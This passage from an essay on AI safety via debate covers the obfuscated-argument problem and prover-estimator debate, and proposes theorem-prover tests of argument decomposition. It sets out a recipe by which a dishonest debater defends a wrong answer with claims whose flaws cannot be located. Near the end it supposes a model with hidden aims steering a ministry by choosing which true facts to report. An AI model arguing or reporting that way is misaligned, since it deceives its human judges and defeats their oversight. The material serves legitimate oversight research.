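In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way of doing this called AI safety via debate. One AI defends an answer and another attacks it. They break the disagreement into smaller and smaller claims until a human can settle one directly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes explained that a debate follows one path down a tree like HCH's, so the judge can verify a property of the whole tree without reading all of it.

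An opponent who knows which claim in an argument is false could greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, there are a million claims after six levels. The opponent can lead the judge to a false one among them in six choices.

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that showing people arguments for both a correct and an incorrect answer didn't make their choices more accurate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) cites later experiments that showed some positive signs with language models as debaters and judges.

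### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate assumes that the honest side can find the false claim. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this often fails, based on tests with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong although neither knew where the mistake was.

One example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A standard test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater insists that it has no prime factors. Only factors up to the square root matter, so the debater picks a number X below the square root and makes two claims: there is no factor below X, and none between X and the square root. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which.

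If the honest debater could always tell which half of a range contained a factor, they could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range, which would take about a thousand rounds. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor numbers of this size.

The honest debater's best reply is therefore that one of the claims must be wrong. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the primality test works. In either argument, almost every claim the judge inspects will look fine. If only one of the million claims at the bottom of the tree is false, an opponent who chooses branches at random has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it.

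Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They found the physics cases more worrying. Their recipe starts with an answer that may be wrong. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then repeats this with further subclaims. If the answer is wrong, this eventually produces plenty of false claims that help defend it.

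A judge can't identify these arguments by their length or complexity, because honest arguments can also be long and complex. In the physics debates, one honest argument tree had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. To favour the honest side at the bottom of such trees, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, a requirement Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. They conclude that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many errors to overturn its conclusion.

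Nobody has to find the flaw in a formal proof sketch, because no prover can complete a sketch that has a false subgoal. But a human can't check a million claims in a debate, so someone has to say which ones to check.

The same difficulty could arise with the flu plan. An experienced epidemiologist might be sure from past campaigns that a 200-step case for vaccinating schoolchildren was wrong, but be unable to say which step was wrong. A minister who took this inability as an admission that the case was sound would adopt a bad plan.

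### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose shifting this burden to the side making the argument. In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the estimator wins if neither side can find a flaw.

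In the RSA example, suppose the hidden factor is equally likely to be below or above X. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 50%. The prover would have to know which side the factor is on to object successfully. A prover that can't factor the number can do no better than guess, so it gains nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game:

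- An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, with computation not much greater than the prover's.
- An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can split the claim into subproblems that it can solve, and if the argument is stable.

Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect whether the main claim is true. If an argument needs all 100 of its independent subclaims to be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%, the chance that all are true is only about 37%, and an honest prover may lose even though every subclaim is correct. An argument that needs only 60 of the 100 to be true would hardly be affected. The case for the flu plan would be more stable if the plan still made sense with 50% consent instead of 60%, or if several independent studies supported the main link between children and older people.

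By this standard, a formal proof is about as fragile as an argument can be, since one false step can ruin it. Such proofs are usable only because the kernel leaves practically no doubt about any step. When people have to judge the steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on many imprecise claims being exactly right. Their method rejects some good arguments as a result, but they consider this the safer error, and the prover needs only one stable argument for its claim.

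The proofs also assume that the question can be broken down into pieces a human can judge, and that those judgments are correct. The guarantee applies to an equilibrium of the game, where neither side can do much better by changing its strategy, so it helps only if training comes close to one. It also covers average performance over many questions, so a protocol could satisfy it and still fail on a rare but important question.

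An earlier version of the theory defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### What theorem provers can test

Theorem provers can test whether models can find useful decompositions, which any HCH-like system would need. Goedel-Architect's lead over a single agent with the same model suggests that models often can in mathematics.

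Formal checkers can show how often a proposed decomposition is wrong. Without a checker, the model would probably have given plausible arguments for some of the false lemmas that Goedel-Architect disproved, and the final answer might have relied on those lemmas.

Ordinary prover runs don't show whether unchecked answers combine safely, because the kernel rejects the wrong ones. A better test could have a language model judge every subgoal while researchers keep Lean's verdicts hidden until the end, then count how many finished proofs were wrong. This would probably understate the errors to expect on policy questions, since each subgoal would still be a precise Lean statement that includes its assumptions.

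A prover's success also doesn't show whether some part of the computation pursues aims of its own. Unless the checker has a bug, a model with such aims can still only prove the lemma or fail. A model advising a ministry on its flu plan would have far more freedom, because it could steer the ministry by choosing which true facts to report.

The closest parallel to such behaviour in theorem proving is the invalid proofs from DeepSeek's 7B model, but the training reward could explain those without hidden aims. Lean users could also expose them quickly, because Lean defines exactly what a valid proof is. Auditors of the flu plan would have no comparably exact definition of a valid recommendation.
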